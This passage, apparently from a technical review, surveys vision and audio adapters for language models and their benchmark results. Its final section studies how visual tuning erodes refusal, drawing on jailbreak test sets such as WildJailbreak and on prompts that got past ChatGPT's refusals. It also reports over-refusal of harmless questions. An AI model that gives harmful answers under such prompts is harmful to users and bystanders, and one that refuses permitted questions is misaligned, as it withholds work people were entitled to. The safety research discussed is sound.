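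The type of control matters too. For the Laguna tests, numinousmuses replaced the image's vectors with random noise instead of removing them. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions with traps, the model scored 51.67% with the image and 4.33% with noise. Guessing gives 50%, so the noise had evidently stopped the model from answering properly. The 47-point gap reflects the damage done by noise more than the model's ability to see, and the gaps in the Laguna tests can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues.

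### The effect of a larger language model

Lee and colleagues' four Qwen3 adapters allow a fairer comparison of sizes, because they share the same encoder, data and settings.

| Qwen3 model | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | BLINK, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 31.9% | 49.1% | 44.4% |
| 8 billion | 41.3% | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| 14 billion | 45.3% | 62.6% | 49.8% |
| 32 billion | 43.4% | 64.2% | 52.6% |

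MMMU-Pro scores rose with language model size up to 14 billion weights and then levelled off, while blind scores stayed roughly flat. The adapter has about 50 million weights at every model size, so the larger language models seem to make better use of similar visual input.

GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra scored about 12 points higher than the best Qwen3 model, but size is only one possible reason. Their training used different software, rewards and judges. They could also write up to 131,072 tokens before answering, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3, which is a large advantage on exam questions.

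Lee and colleagues conclude that the task, not the language model, limits the score, because the two large models finished within 0.1 points of each other. Their later result is hard to reconcile with this. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with an adapter trained by the same recipe. Its blind score was 41.9%, about the same as GLM-5.2's, so the images added 21 points, compared with 14.5 for GLM-5.2. The test settings differed slightly and each adapter was trained only once, but a six-point gap is too large to be consistent with a ceiling at 57%.

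### What the models see and miss

An adapter can draw on knowledge that is not in its training data. Baseten's first GLM-5.2 adapter named Stephen Hawking in a photograph 26% of the time, although his name appeared nowhere in the data. Its other answers included Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, so the image tokens often conveyed "famous physicist" without identifying which one. LLaVA recognised Elon Musk, who was also absent from its training data, even in a picture of him dressed as a dog.

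Images help most when they contain data that the question doesn't repeat. GLM-5.2's score on MMMU's accounting questions rose from 36.7% to 56.7% when it was given the image. Its art score fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, but judging by the percentages, each subject had about 30 questions, so the drop is only two answers. On BLINK, the largest gains were 24.4 points for spatial relations and 20.2 for relative depth. The score for locating objects rose by only 4.1 points.

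Lee and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3 on deliberately damaged images. Very heavy noise lowered its exam score by 21.4 points to 41.3%, almost exactly its blind score, and making the images 12 times brighter lowered it by 17.5 points. Mild noise, smaller increases in brightness and the removal of all colour had no clear effect, though the colour result partly reflects the exam, where few answers depend on colour.

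GLM-5.2 largely failed at comparing several images. It gave no readable answer to 44.5% of these questions, compared with 1.7% without the images. The scoring program replaced each unreadable answer with a random choice, which raises the score. After subtracting the random choices expected to be correct, its accuracy on the readable answers was about 42%, still close to chance.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to training on single images and write that cross-image comparison does not emerge at any size. Nemotron-3-Ultra is a partial exception, since it gained 8.8 points from the images even though 30% of its answers were unreadable. The same correction gives about 51% for the readable answers.

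In other cases the model follows the wording of a question over what the picture shows. The Laguna adapter scored 74% on questions about text in images, so it clearly receives visual detail, but it scored at chance on HallusionBench. Numinousmuses explains that the model doesn't reliably contradict a false premise in a question, and that the training data contained almost no examples of doing so.

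Lee and colleagues see a similar override in BLINK's relative reflectance task, which asks which of two marked points lies on a darker surface. GLM-5.2 scored 42.5% without the image and 28.4% with it, while Qwen3-32B scored 41.0% with the image. They say that visual information reaches GLM-5.2 but is overridden by the model's prior, the answer it would favour from the text alone. That explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because following the prior would have kept GLM-5.2 near 42.5%. Reasoning about the image seems to have led the model away from a better guess.

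### Teaching one skill with 1,000 examples

Some of these gaps close with very little extra data. Lee and colleagues continued training GLM-5.2's projector on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, for ten passes over each set. They combined the pictures in each BLINK question into a single image and scored the options by the probability the model assigned them, so the starting scores differ from those above.

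| Task | Before | After | Change on the other 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a point between two photographs | 26.2% | 56.4% | +3.6 |
| Judging which picture is most similar | 57.8% | 84.4% | +5.9 |
| Matching art styles | 53.8% | 76.9% | +2.5 |
| Matching the same part on different objects | 23.7% | 40.3% | +7.4 |
| Locating objects | 47.5% | 63.1% | +4.1 |
| Relative reflectance | 27.6% | 35.8% | +4.8 |
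| Jigsaw pieces | 50.7% | 56.7% | −0.2 |
| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% | +2.8 |

The encoder's output must already contain much of the information these tasks require, because neither the encoder nor the language model changed. Several of the tasks involve comparing pictures, so a lack of visual information doesn't fully explain GLM-5.2's trouble with multiple images. However, the models received the pictures combined into one image, so the experiment doesn't establish that they can compare separate images.

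The projector's gains did not always transfer. On jigsaw problems built like the training examples, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 81.6%, but on BLINK's own jigsaws it rose by only six points. The gains on the 13 untrained tasks may come partly from practice with the question format. With Qwen3-32B, the same training helped about as much on most tasks, but raised the score for matching parts of objects by only 1.4 points and lowered the counting score by 3.3.

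### Compared with models trained on images

Adapters can bring a text model up to the level of modest vision models. Baseten compared its first GLM-5.2 adapter, which scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, to Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025. umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* connects a later version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to Kimi K3's encoder through cross-attention and scores 54.56% on MMMU. This score falls between those of two much smaller and older models trained on images, Pixtral 12B (52.5%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (58.6%). The published scores come from different test settings, but a language model of this size should score higher if it could see as well as those two models.

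Numinousmuses says that models trained end to end on images score considerably higher on the tests used for Laguna, and expects that no amount of projector training will close the gap. This prediction is plausible but unproven, since none of these projects trained the same language model both ways on the same data. GLM-5.3's 21-point gain also suggests that the limit for adapters is still rising.

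DeepSeek has since added vision to V4 Flash itself by attaching visual modules and continuing to train the model. It reports large improvements on agent tasks that involve images. The model also kept its text skills, with its score on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, rising from 82.7 to 83.9. The newer V4.1 Flash has its own image encoder, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. A laboratory that can afford further training can therefore add vision without losing text skills, and an outside developer's adapter may be useful only until the next release.

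### No tests of refusal

None of the 2026 adapter projects with published results for GLM-5.2, Laguna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or gpt-oss reports whether the model still refuses harmful requests when an image is present. Lee and colleagues tested performance on exams, perception and damaged pictures. Autotrust checked that gpt-oss-120b could still write code. a480 ran two trial image requests on the final system and lists the comparison of its text behaviour with the original model's as unfinished.

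Numinousmuses comes closest to addressing the subject by guaranteeing that Laguna's text behaviour is identical to the original's when the prompt contains no image. The guarantee covers refusals of text-only requests, but not conversations with images, which are the reason to install the adapter. The two gpt-oss-20b projects can't make the same guarantee while their LoRA weights are active.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues screened LLaVA's inputs outside the model, passing users' text through OpenAI's moderation filter and their pictures through a filter for explicit or otherwise harmful images. Neither filter checks for harmful requests made by combining harmless-looking text with a harmless-looking picture.

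## Adding audio: long signals, speech and other sounds

An audio adapter has to shorten its input as well as convert it. Whisper and WavLM produce 50 vectors per second of sound, or 1,500 for half a minute. A person talking at an ordinary pace says about 75 words in that time, or roughly 100 text tokens. If every vector became an audio token, the language model would process about 15 audio tokens for each text token of the transcript.

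Audio adapters otherwise resemble image adapters. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) identifies projectors and Q-Formers as the two popular types and notes that developers often freeze both the encoder and the language model.

### Shortening the sequence

The simplest method is to stack neighbouring vectors. Kubo and colleagues, of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, used it in September 2026 to connect WavLM to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They join eight consecutive vectors of 1,024 numbers into one of 8,192. A single affine layer then converts it to the length of the model's embeddings, which is also 1,024:

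h = W · [z₁; z₂; …; z₈] + b

W has 1,024 rows and 8,192 columns, so the layer has about 8.4 million weights. The 50 vectors a second become 6.25 audio tokens a second, so 30 seconds of sound takes about 188 positions.

Stacking passes every number on to the affine layer, and training determines what that layer keeps. Other methods discard detail earlier. *SLM* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2023) drops three quarters of the encoder's vectors at random. *SpeechQualityLLM* (Monjur and Nirjon, 2025), a system that rates the sound quality of calls, averages each ten-second clip down to 128 vectors before projecting them.

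A Q-Former can produce the same number of audio tokens for any recording, but then longer recordings are represented in less detail. With 64 tokens, a two-second question gets 32 per second and a half-minute clip gets about two. Fixing the number of tokens per second has a different weakness, because a fast speaker fits more words into each token. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that hesitations and drawn-out vowels also disturb the match between audio tokens and words.

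They therefore give their Q-Former as many queries as the transcript has tokens. No transcript is available when the model is in use, so a small network estimates the number of tokens from the speech. Compared with a fixed number of queries, this improved results on three of their four tests by only about 1%. The fourth test measures how much less often a model follows instructions about spoken input than its original language model does, and this loss fell from 18.26% to 12.18%.

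### Four systems and what they train

SLM, from Google DeepMind, connects a frozen speech encoder of 2 billion weights to a frozen language model of 13 billion. Its adapter has two transformer layers with 156 million weights, making it much larger than LLaVA's projector and able to combine information across time. Wang and colleagues tried one to eight layers and found that adding a second clearly improved results, but adding more did not.

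The frozen language model could still use its prompt to interpret the sound. SLM transcribed a request to open the game Hay Day as "Can you open hi day please?", but got the name right when the prompt listed it among several possible names. This ability came from the language model. When Wang and colleagues used language models that had not learned to follow instructions, the resulting systems could not follow new instructions either.

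Ultravox, from Fixie.ai, has a simpler adapter. *Sunflower-Speech*, which reuses the design for Ugandan languages, describes it as a two-layer projector with eightfold stacking. According to the project's repository, *Ultravox*, training version 0.4 takes two to three hours on eight H100 processors, with both the encoder and the language model frozen. Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox* reports that the developers also tuned the Whisper encoder for version 0.6. The card for Ultravox v0.7 describes the same recipe with GLM 4.6 as the frozen language model.

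Ultravox trains its adapter to make the language model respond to speech as it would to a transcript. The language model processes the transcript and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the adapter until the audio leads to similar probabilities. This efficiently preserves the model's usual answers, but a transcript doesn't record tone of voice or background noise, so the method does little to train the adapter to pass them on.

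According to the repository, an existing adapter will also keep working if someone fine-tunes the language model, but it provides no measurements to support this. Results from Yue and colleagues cast some doubt on the claim, because their vision adapters failed when the language model's early layers changed. Adapters may keep working after light fine-tuning but fail after larger changes.

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for speech, music and everyday sounds. It uses two encoders, Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds. Both produce 50 vectors a second, so the vectors can be joined in pairs. A Q-Former then summarises each window of 17 pairs, about a third of a second, as one audio token. This gives 88 tokens for half a minute of audio and preserves the order of the sounds, which matters for transcription. Tang and colleagues trained the Q-Former together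 with LoRA weights in the language model, Vicuna, so SALMONN counts as a tuned model.

*DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps Llama 3.1 frozen and gives it the sound in two forms. A Q-Former turns vectors from four layers of a frozen Whisper encoder into 64 audio tokens. If a detector finds speech in the recording, Whisper's decoder also writes a transcript, which enters the language model as ordinary text after the audio tokens. Because the transcript supplies the words, the Q-Former can specialise in the other information in the recording, and a high score on spoken questions is weak evidence of how well it works.

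To make the training data, Lu and colleagues described each clip in text and had Llama write an answer. For a sad woman's voice asking "If not me, then who?", Llama wrote "A melancholic, introspective tone, questioning one's identity and purpose." They then trained the adapter so that Llama would give the same answer when it received the audio instead of the text. Training on 7,000 hours of audio and 5 million examples took five days on eight A100 processors.

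| System | Language model | Trained parts | Audio tokens for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | mT0-MT, 13 billion, frozen | Two transformer layers, 156 million weights | A quarter of the encoder's vectors |
| Ultravox v0.6 | Several, 8 to 70 billion, frozen | Projector and Whisper encoder | About 188 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna, 13 billion, LoRA-tuned | Q-Former and LoRA, 33 million weights | 88 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, frozen | Q-Former, 131 million weights | 64, plus any transcript |

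### Why speech is easier than other sounds

Speech recognition suits an adapter well. Whisper's encoder was trained to transcribe speech, so its vectors already distinguish words. The transcript follows the order of the sounds, and the language model can predict many of its words from the preceding ones. A recording of a dog barking near a passing train has no such sequence of words. The language model needs information about what made each sound, when, and how loudly, and an encoder trained for transcription may have kept little of this.

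To test how useful a transcript is on its own, Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only Whisper's transcript of each recording and compared its performance with that of DeSTA2.5-Audio on MMAU, a multiple-choice test about recordings.

| Type of recording | Transcript only | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Everyday sounds | 38.4% | 60.7% |
| Music | 46.4% | 52.7% |

The audio tokens added 22 points for everyday sounds and about one for speech. On VoiceBench, where the instructions are spoken, the transcript alone did better, scoring 77.5 overall compared with 74.5. Mistakes in transcripts make results worse, however. In SLM's French-to-English translation tests, transcribing first and then translating scored 32 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the direct system scored 38.

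A larger language model improves answers about speech more than it improves transcription. Ultravox v0.6 with an 8-billion-weight Llama got 2.09% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Switching to a 70-billion-weight Llama raised that error rate to 2.55%, but it also raised the score on a test of reasoning about spoken questions from 69.7% to 85.5%.

Other sounds are difficult partly because training examples are scarce. Ultravox 0.5 never flagged recordings of pure noise. After the developers added noise to the training data and taught the system to write a special marker for it, version 0.6 flagged at least 97% of such recordings. However, telling noise from speech is much easier than naming a sound.

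Even when information reaches the language model, the answer may not reflect it. Lu and colleagues compared DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal vectors for animal recordings with its vectors for sentences such as "There is a cat". Choosing the closest sentence identified the animal 66.2% of the time, while the model answered correctly 58.8% of the time when asked directly. The match appeared only around layer 22 of 32. However, they measured it at a position after the recording, so the audio tokens may contain the information in earlier layers, before that position gathers it.

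Speech vectors also don't need to closely resemble text vectors to be useful. Kim and colleagues compared the two using a similarity score, where 1 means they are arranged identically. Four existing systems scored between 0.36 and 0.43, and Kim and colleagues' system scored 0.64. Another version of their system reached 0.71 but did worse on every test they report for both versions, so making the vectors too similar can hurt performance.

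### One language model, three ways of adding audio

Kubo and colleagues tested how much freezing the language model reduces accuracy. They built three systems from Qwen3-0.6B and WavLM. They tuned the encoder with LoRA in all three, so "frozen" refers only to the language model.

The first system has a frozen language model and the 8.4-million-weight affine layer described above. The LoRA-tuned system has the same layer, plus rank-16 LoRA weights in the language model. The third system keeps the language model frozen but replaces the affine layer with a larger module called an injector, which writes into the attention cache.

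In this cache, each layer of the language model stores its keys and values for every input position, for use when the model writes its answer. Audio tokens normally pass through the whole language model to produce these keys and values. The injector instead computes them for every layer directly from the sound, using convolutions that combine each vector with its neighbours in time. It can therefore supply different information to each layer, whereas a projector can influence the model only through its input.

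The injector was hard to train at first because hardly any error signal reaches it if its keys attract too little attention. Kubo and colleagues therefore started its keys and values at the typical scale of Qwen3's own. They also shifted and stretched the audio's positions at random during training to prepare the system for unfamiliar lengths. Together, the two measures cut the word error rate on recordings over 25 seconds, longer than any in the training data, from 120.68% to 4.70%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.)

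The main comparison covers three tasks. LibriSpeech tests transcription, with "clean" and "other" sets for easier and harder recordings. In Clotho-AQA, the model answers questions about everyday sounds, and in CochlScene it identifies where a recording was made. All the figures are error rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Frozen, projector | Frozen, injector | LoRA-tuned, projector |
|---|---|---|---|
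| LibriSpeech development, clean | 2.22% | 1.91% | 2.16% |
| LibriSpeech development, other | 4.07% | 3.73% | 3.68% |
| LibriSpeech test, clean | 2.33% | 2.07% | 2.26% |
| LibriSpeech test, other | 4.25% | 3.91% | 4.01% |
| Clotho-AQA | 62.6% | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| CochlScene | 52.9% | 41.7% | 32.7% |

On speech, the three systems are within 0.4 points of one another, and the frozen model with the injector does best on three of the four sets. On other sounds, the frozen model with a projector is far behind the tuned model. The injector closes about 90% of that gap on Clotho-AQA, but only 55% on CochlScene.

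The injector was also faster, processing one of the LibriSpeech sets in 157 seconds compared with 200 for the tuned system, because the audio bypasses the language model. Kubo and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with larger language models, but they tested only this small one.

The system with the injector has 195 million more weights than the others, so its better scores may come partly from its size, and they don't show that writing into the cache helped. The training data also favoured speech, with LibriSpeech making up 90% of the mix and four datasets about other sounds sharing the remaining 10%. Kubo and colleagues chose their training settings mainly by the error rate on LibriSpeech. A frozen model with a projector might do better on other sounds if the mix were more even.

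### How large the adapter needs to be

An experiment with a different small model suggests that model size does matter. In *Mellow*, Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues (2025) connected an audio encoder to GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights, through three kinds of adapter. They trained each one twice, first with GPT-2 frozen and then with GPT-2 tuned as well.

| Adapter | MMAU, frozen | MMAU, tuned | Clotho-AQA, frozen | Clotho-AQA, tuned |
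|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 26.1% | 40.0% | 53.2% | 70.9% |
| Two layers | 25.9% | 41.3% | 55.2% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 30.2% | 41.4% | 62.4% | 70.9% |

The transformer adapter, which has about 39 million more weights than the linear one, was nine points more accurate on Clotho-AQA when GPT-2 was frozen, but no more accurate when GPT-2 was tuned. A tuned language model can compensate for a crude adapter because the adapter no longer has to do all the adjusting.

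Even with the transformer, the frozen GPT-2 scored only about four points above chance on MMAU. GPT-2 never learned to follow instructions, and Wang and colleagues had already found that an adapter cannot add this skill. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a frozen chat model would do.

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that an adapter for a frozen language model has to grow in proportion to the model. They tested only very small language models, and the tiny projector for GLM-5.2 is evidence against this rule, at least for images.

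DeSTA2.5-Audio also shows that a frozen model can do well on other sounds. In a smaller training run, Lu and colleagues added LoRA weights to Llama while keeping their Q-Former and data the same. The average MMAU score rose only from 54.4% to 55.5%, and the score for everyday sounds fell from 57.7% to 53.5%. Their frozen setup used a much larger adapter than the projector in the Sakana AI experiment, a language model more than ten times the size, and far more varied training data. Any of these could explain why freezing Llama lowered the average score so little.

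### What audio tuning does to text

In the Sakana AI experiment, tuning with LoRA badly damaged the language model's performance on text.

| Text test | Original or frozen | Tuned on audio |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 57.8% | 2.0% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| WikiText-2, prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.88 | 1.32 |

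The two frozen systems keep the original scores by construction.

A fall from 57.8% to 2.0% is extreme, and the conditions made a large loss likely. The model is small, and every training example involved audio, with no ordinary text to preserve its other skills. Most of the answers were transcripts, and the rest were mainly short answers and labels. A mathematics problem requires several steps of written reasoning. The tuned model may have lost its tendency to write out solutions more than its ability to calculate. But its prediction error also rose on WikiText-2, which doesn't require it to compose an answer, so the damage went beyond that tendency.

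SALMONN is a clearer case of lost habits. After training on transcription, sound descriptions and other audio tasks, it often did one of those tasks instead of following its instructions. It followed instructions in 29% of trials when answering spoken questions, and in none when asked to write a story about a recording. Tang and colleagues restored much of this ability by halving the strength of the LoRA weights during use, though transcription got somewhat worse. They then had the weakened model write 12 stories and trained the full-strength model on them for 12 steps. This raised the rates to 98% and 100% with almost no change in transcription, so the model had still had the skills.

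The amount of tuning also matters. In the Mellow experiments, a language model with all 135 million weights tuned could no longer answer simple questions such as what colour the sky is, while one tuned with LoRA, which changed about 0.46 million weights, still could. But the GSM8K result shows that LoRA alone does not protect a model's existing abilities.

Lu and colleagues found that the source of the training answers can matter more than whether the language model is frozen. They measured how much less often each system followed format instructions, such as a length limit, than the original language model did on text. When Llama had written the training answers, the drop was 2.15% with Llama frozen and 2.52% with LoRA. When Qwen2.5 had written them, the drop with LoRA rose to 10.11%, and the frozen version produced repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth pass through the answers.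 They attribute this failure to the adapter having to imitate another model's style as well as learn to convey sound.

Kim and colleagues describe another failure. Systems trained only to transcribe often attend to the speech but ignore the written instruction given with it. An adapter can learn this behavior even when the language model is frozen, just as GLM-5.2's projector learned to suppress reasoning.

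## How visual instruction tuning erodes refusal

Refusal depends on the language model's weights, which visual instruction tuning usually changes along with the projector's. After this tuning, one well-studied chat model gave harmful answers about five times as often, even to requests without an image, although its training data had passed a filter for harmful material. Tuning on harmless text can do similar damage, so the images may not be the cause.

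### LLaMA-2 Chat before and after

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, ran the most detailed test. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who built the GLM-5.2 projector.) They started with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a 2023 Meta model trained for safety with reinforcement learning, and followed LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe, which changes the language model's weights only in the second stage. This took about six hours on four H100 processors.

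One study tested whether harmless data could weaken refusal, first removing unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion weights, checked every question and answer, and a second program looked for explicit images. The study dropped any example that either one flagged.

The model was tested every 400 training steps. The text tests were SorryBench, a set of harmful requests in many categories, and WildJailbreak, which contains prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Three other sets combined harmful requests with images. XSTest measured how often the model refused harmless requests.

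| Measure | Original | After visual training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Harmful-response rate, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Harmful-response rate, text average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful-response rate, image average | Not applicable | 96.2% |
| Refusal of harmless questions, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy on seven tests of other text abilities | 51.4% | 51.4% |

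In the text tests, both models received the same requests without images, so the rise from 10.4% to 54.4% comes from the changed weights. The rate climbed as training went on.

The text averages seem to weight WildJailbreak nearly eight times as heavily as SorryBench, probably because WildJailbreak has more prompts. Unweighted means of the two rows above would be 8.7% and 42.2%. The 54.4% average therefore mostly reflects requests written to defeat refusals. On SorryBench, the tuned model gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests, still four times the original rate.

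The figure for requests with images has no baseline, because LLaMA-2 Chat could not take images before the training. The finished model almost never handled these requests safely, but it may never have learned to refuse when part of a request is a picture, so the figure doesn't show that the model lost an ability it once had.

### How far to trust the classifier

Llama Guard 3 also classified all the answers as safe or unsafe. If it misses a kind of harm, examples of that harm stay in the training data and similar answers count as safe. It processes only text, so it classified the answers to image requests without the images.

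A safety classifier can also mark harmless answers as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions until it answered even harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes many questions that ask for a word or a short phrase, so a model tuned on it might also answer harmful requests this briefly and be misclassified in the same way.

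Such errors may inflate the rates but are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Lee, Kim and colleagues give examples of full harmful answers, including malicious code that the original model had refused to write.

### Lost caution and lost judgement

The original model was far too cautious, refusing 68.0% of XSTest's harmless questions. The tuned model refused only 19.6%, which most users would consider an improvement. A general increase in willingness to answer could explain both this drop and some of the rise in harmful answers.

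Results from another language model suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied the same recipe to Vicuna 7B, which was less cautious to begin with. Its harmful-response rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while its refusal rate on harmless questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. Vicuna had therefore lost some of its ability to treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

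This evidence has two problems. The four published scores for the Vicuna version match those of the released LLaVA-1.5 7B to the last digit, so the two may be the same model. If so, its training data had not been through the filter. The paper's main text also describes measuring over-refusal by searching for refusal keywords, while an appendix describes using GPT-4 as the judge. These methods could score an answer differently if it apologises and then helps.

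The damage was also selective. Across seven tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages, LLaMA-2 Chat's average accuracy stayed at 51.4%. Its trivia score rose by 2.9 points and its school mathematics score fell by 1.5. A developer who checked only such tests would conclude that the visual training had not harmed the text model. But none of the seven directly tests exact output formats, where *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* found large losses.

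More training on images did not necessarily weaken refusal further. After further tuning on conversations about images, the Vicuna version's harmful-response rate on text was 57.6%, about the same as before. Most of the loss of refusal had evidently happened by the end of the first round of tuning.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also tested some released vision-language models. On text, the harmful-response rate was 55.8% for LLaVA Next 8B, 56.1% for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and 85.5% for Phi-3-Vision. They did not test the language models inside these systems on their own, so the rates don't show how much of the problem came from adding vision.

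### Three models compared with their originals

A few months earlier, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) had made that comparison for three other models in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, labelling the answers themselves instead of using a classifier. They compared LLaVA-1.5 13B with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B.

The researchers used 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, such as fraud and invasion of privacy. They asked each question on its own and then after each of four introductions that had defeated ChatGPT's refusals, which gave another 160 prompts. The vision-language models received every prompt twice, once with a blank white image and once with a related photograph. The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers into refusals, harmful answers, neutral answers and unusable ones. Neutral answers included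 those that missed the harmful intent but did no harm, such as advice against discrimination in response to a question about how to discriminate.

All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. LLaVA's rate was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the 40 plain questions, a difference of only two or three answers, which could be chance. But it was 27.5 points higher on the 160 prompts with added introductions, a difference of about 44 answers.

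LLaMA-2 Chat showed the same pattern. Its harmful-response rate rose by 20 points on SorryBench and by 47 on WildJailbreak, where the prompts try to get past refusals. Visual tuning seems to damage a model's resistance to such prompts more than its refusal of direct requests. A developer who tests only a few direct requests could easily miss the damage.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues meant the blank image to stand in for a conversation without a picture. But LLaVA-1.5 turns even a white square into image tokens, which the original models never received, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the image. The tests of LLaMA-2 Chat on plain text do isolate the effect of the tuning, though for a different model.

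A related photograph led to more harmful answers than a blank image when the questions were plain, but to fewer when the introductions were added. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that a related photograph encourages the model to answer the question about it, and that a strong introduction outweighs this effect.

They attribute the overall loss mainly to forgetting. To their knowledge, LLaVA's training data never included refusals of malicious requests, so nothing in the training maintained refusal. They could not check this for the other two models, whose developers had not published all their data. Those developers also trained the image encoder for part of the process, which LLaVA's developers did not.

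### The middle layers

Describing the loss of refusal as forgetting leaves open where in the model it happens. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had identified consecutive middle layers in several chat models that matter most for telling malicious questions from normal ones. In LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 6 to 14. The paper proposed freezing these layers during fine-tuning.

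Lee, Kim and colleagues measured how visual training changed these layers. They gave the same harmful questions to the original and the tuned model, then computed the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors at the last input position in each layer. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, so the models processed the questions almost identically there. It fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and to about 0.2 in the deepest layers. The similarity in the middle layers was already fairly low early in training and kept falling.

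This comparison is weak evidence that the middle layers are responsible. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so a low similarity at layer 14 may come from changed weights in any layer up to that one. The deepest layers also differed more than the middle ones. The researchers tested only harmful questions, and the vectors might have diverged just as much for harmless ones, such as a question about cooking.

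The researchers then froze different groups of layers during the second stage of visual training, which is a stronger test.

| Frozen layers | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusal of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
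| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only choice that reduced harmful answers to text prompts. It did not lower scores on the image tests, and the model refused only slightly more harmless questions. The number of frozen layers can't explain the result, because freezing the last 17 layers did not reduce harmful answers and made the model much worse at answering questions about images.

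Freezing these nine supposed safety layers prevented only about a third of the increase from the original model's rate of 10.4%. The rest may have occurred because layers 15 to 31 learned to override the signal from the frozen layers, or because the first six layers changed what the frozen layers received.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The rate of 58.6% with no frozen layers doesn't match the 54.4% in the main results, although both figures are supposed to describe LLaMA-2 Chat after full training. Freezing reduced the rate by 17 points from the higher figure, but by only 13 from the lower one. With Vicuna, the same method reduced the rate by 11 points, from 58.7% to 47.6%. Both models benefited, but each setting seems to have been trained only once.

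With images, freezing the middle layers lowered the rate only to 91.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the safety training these layers preserve is mostly about text. If that is right, freezing the whole text model would not make it refuse harmful requests in images either.

A later paper, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), also found that refusal depends heavily on the middle layers. The weights that carry refusal over from a safety-trained model to its base model were mainly in those layers' feed-forward networks. However, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that when the training data was harmful, freezing layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2 Chat preserved refusal no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Visual training data is much milder, so their result doesn't contradict the partial benefit in the table, but it does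 show that training can undo refusal through whichever layers aren't frozen.

### Would any fine-tuning do the same?

Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to the process of adapting a model to images, because it occurred even with data filtered to remove harmful examples. This result makes it unlikely that harmful examples were the main cause, but it does not show that images were. The language model also spent thousands of steps learning to answer ordinary questions, which researchers already knew could weaken refusal on its own.

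Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provide the closest comparison in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B separately on three harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain written instructions and answers. LLaVA-Instruct is LLaVA's visual instruction data, so they connected the model to a CLIP encoder for that run. Each run made one pass through the data with the same learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 then scored the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share scored 5.

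| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, text | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, text | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, images and text | 0% | 18.8% |

Tuning on the visual dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, weakened refusal the most, but its gap with Alpaca is only about nine answers out of 330, which is well within chance. The gap with Dolly is harder to attribute to chance, but the datasets differ in size, subject and style as well as in whether they include images. Qi and colleagues also used each dataset's own standard system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which can affect refusals too. On these figures, ordinary text tuning could account for most of the loss of refusals that follows visual tuning.

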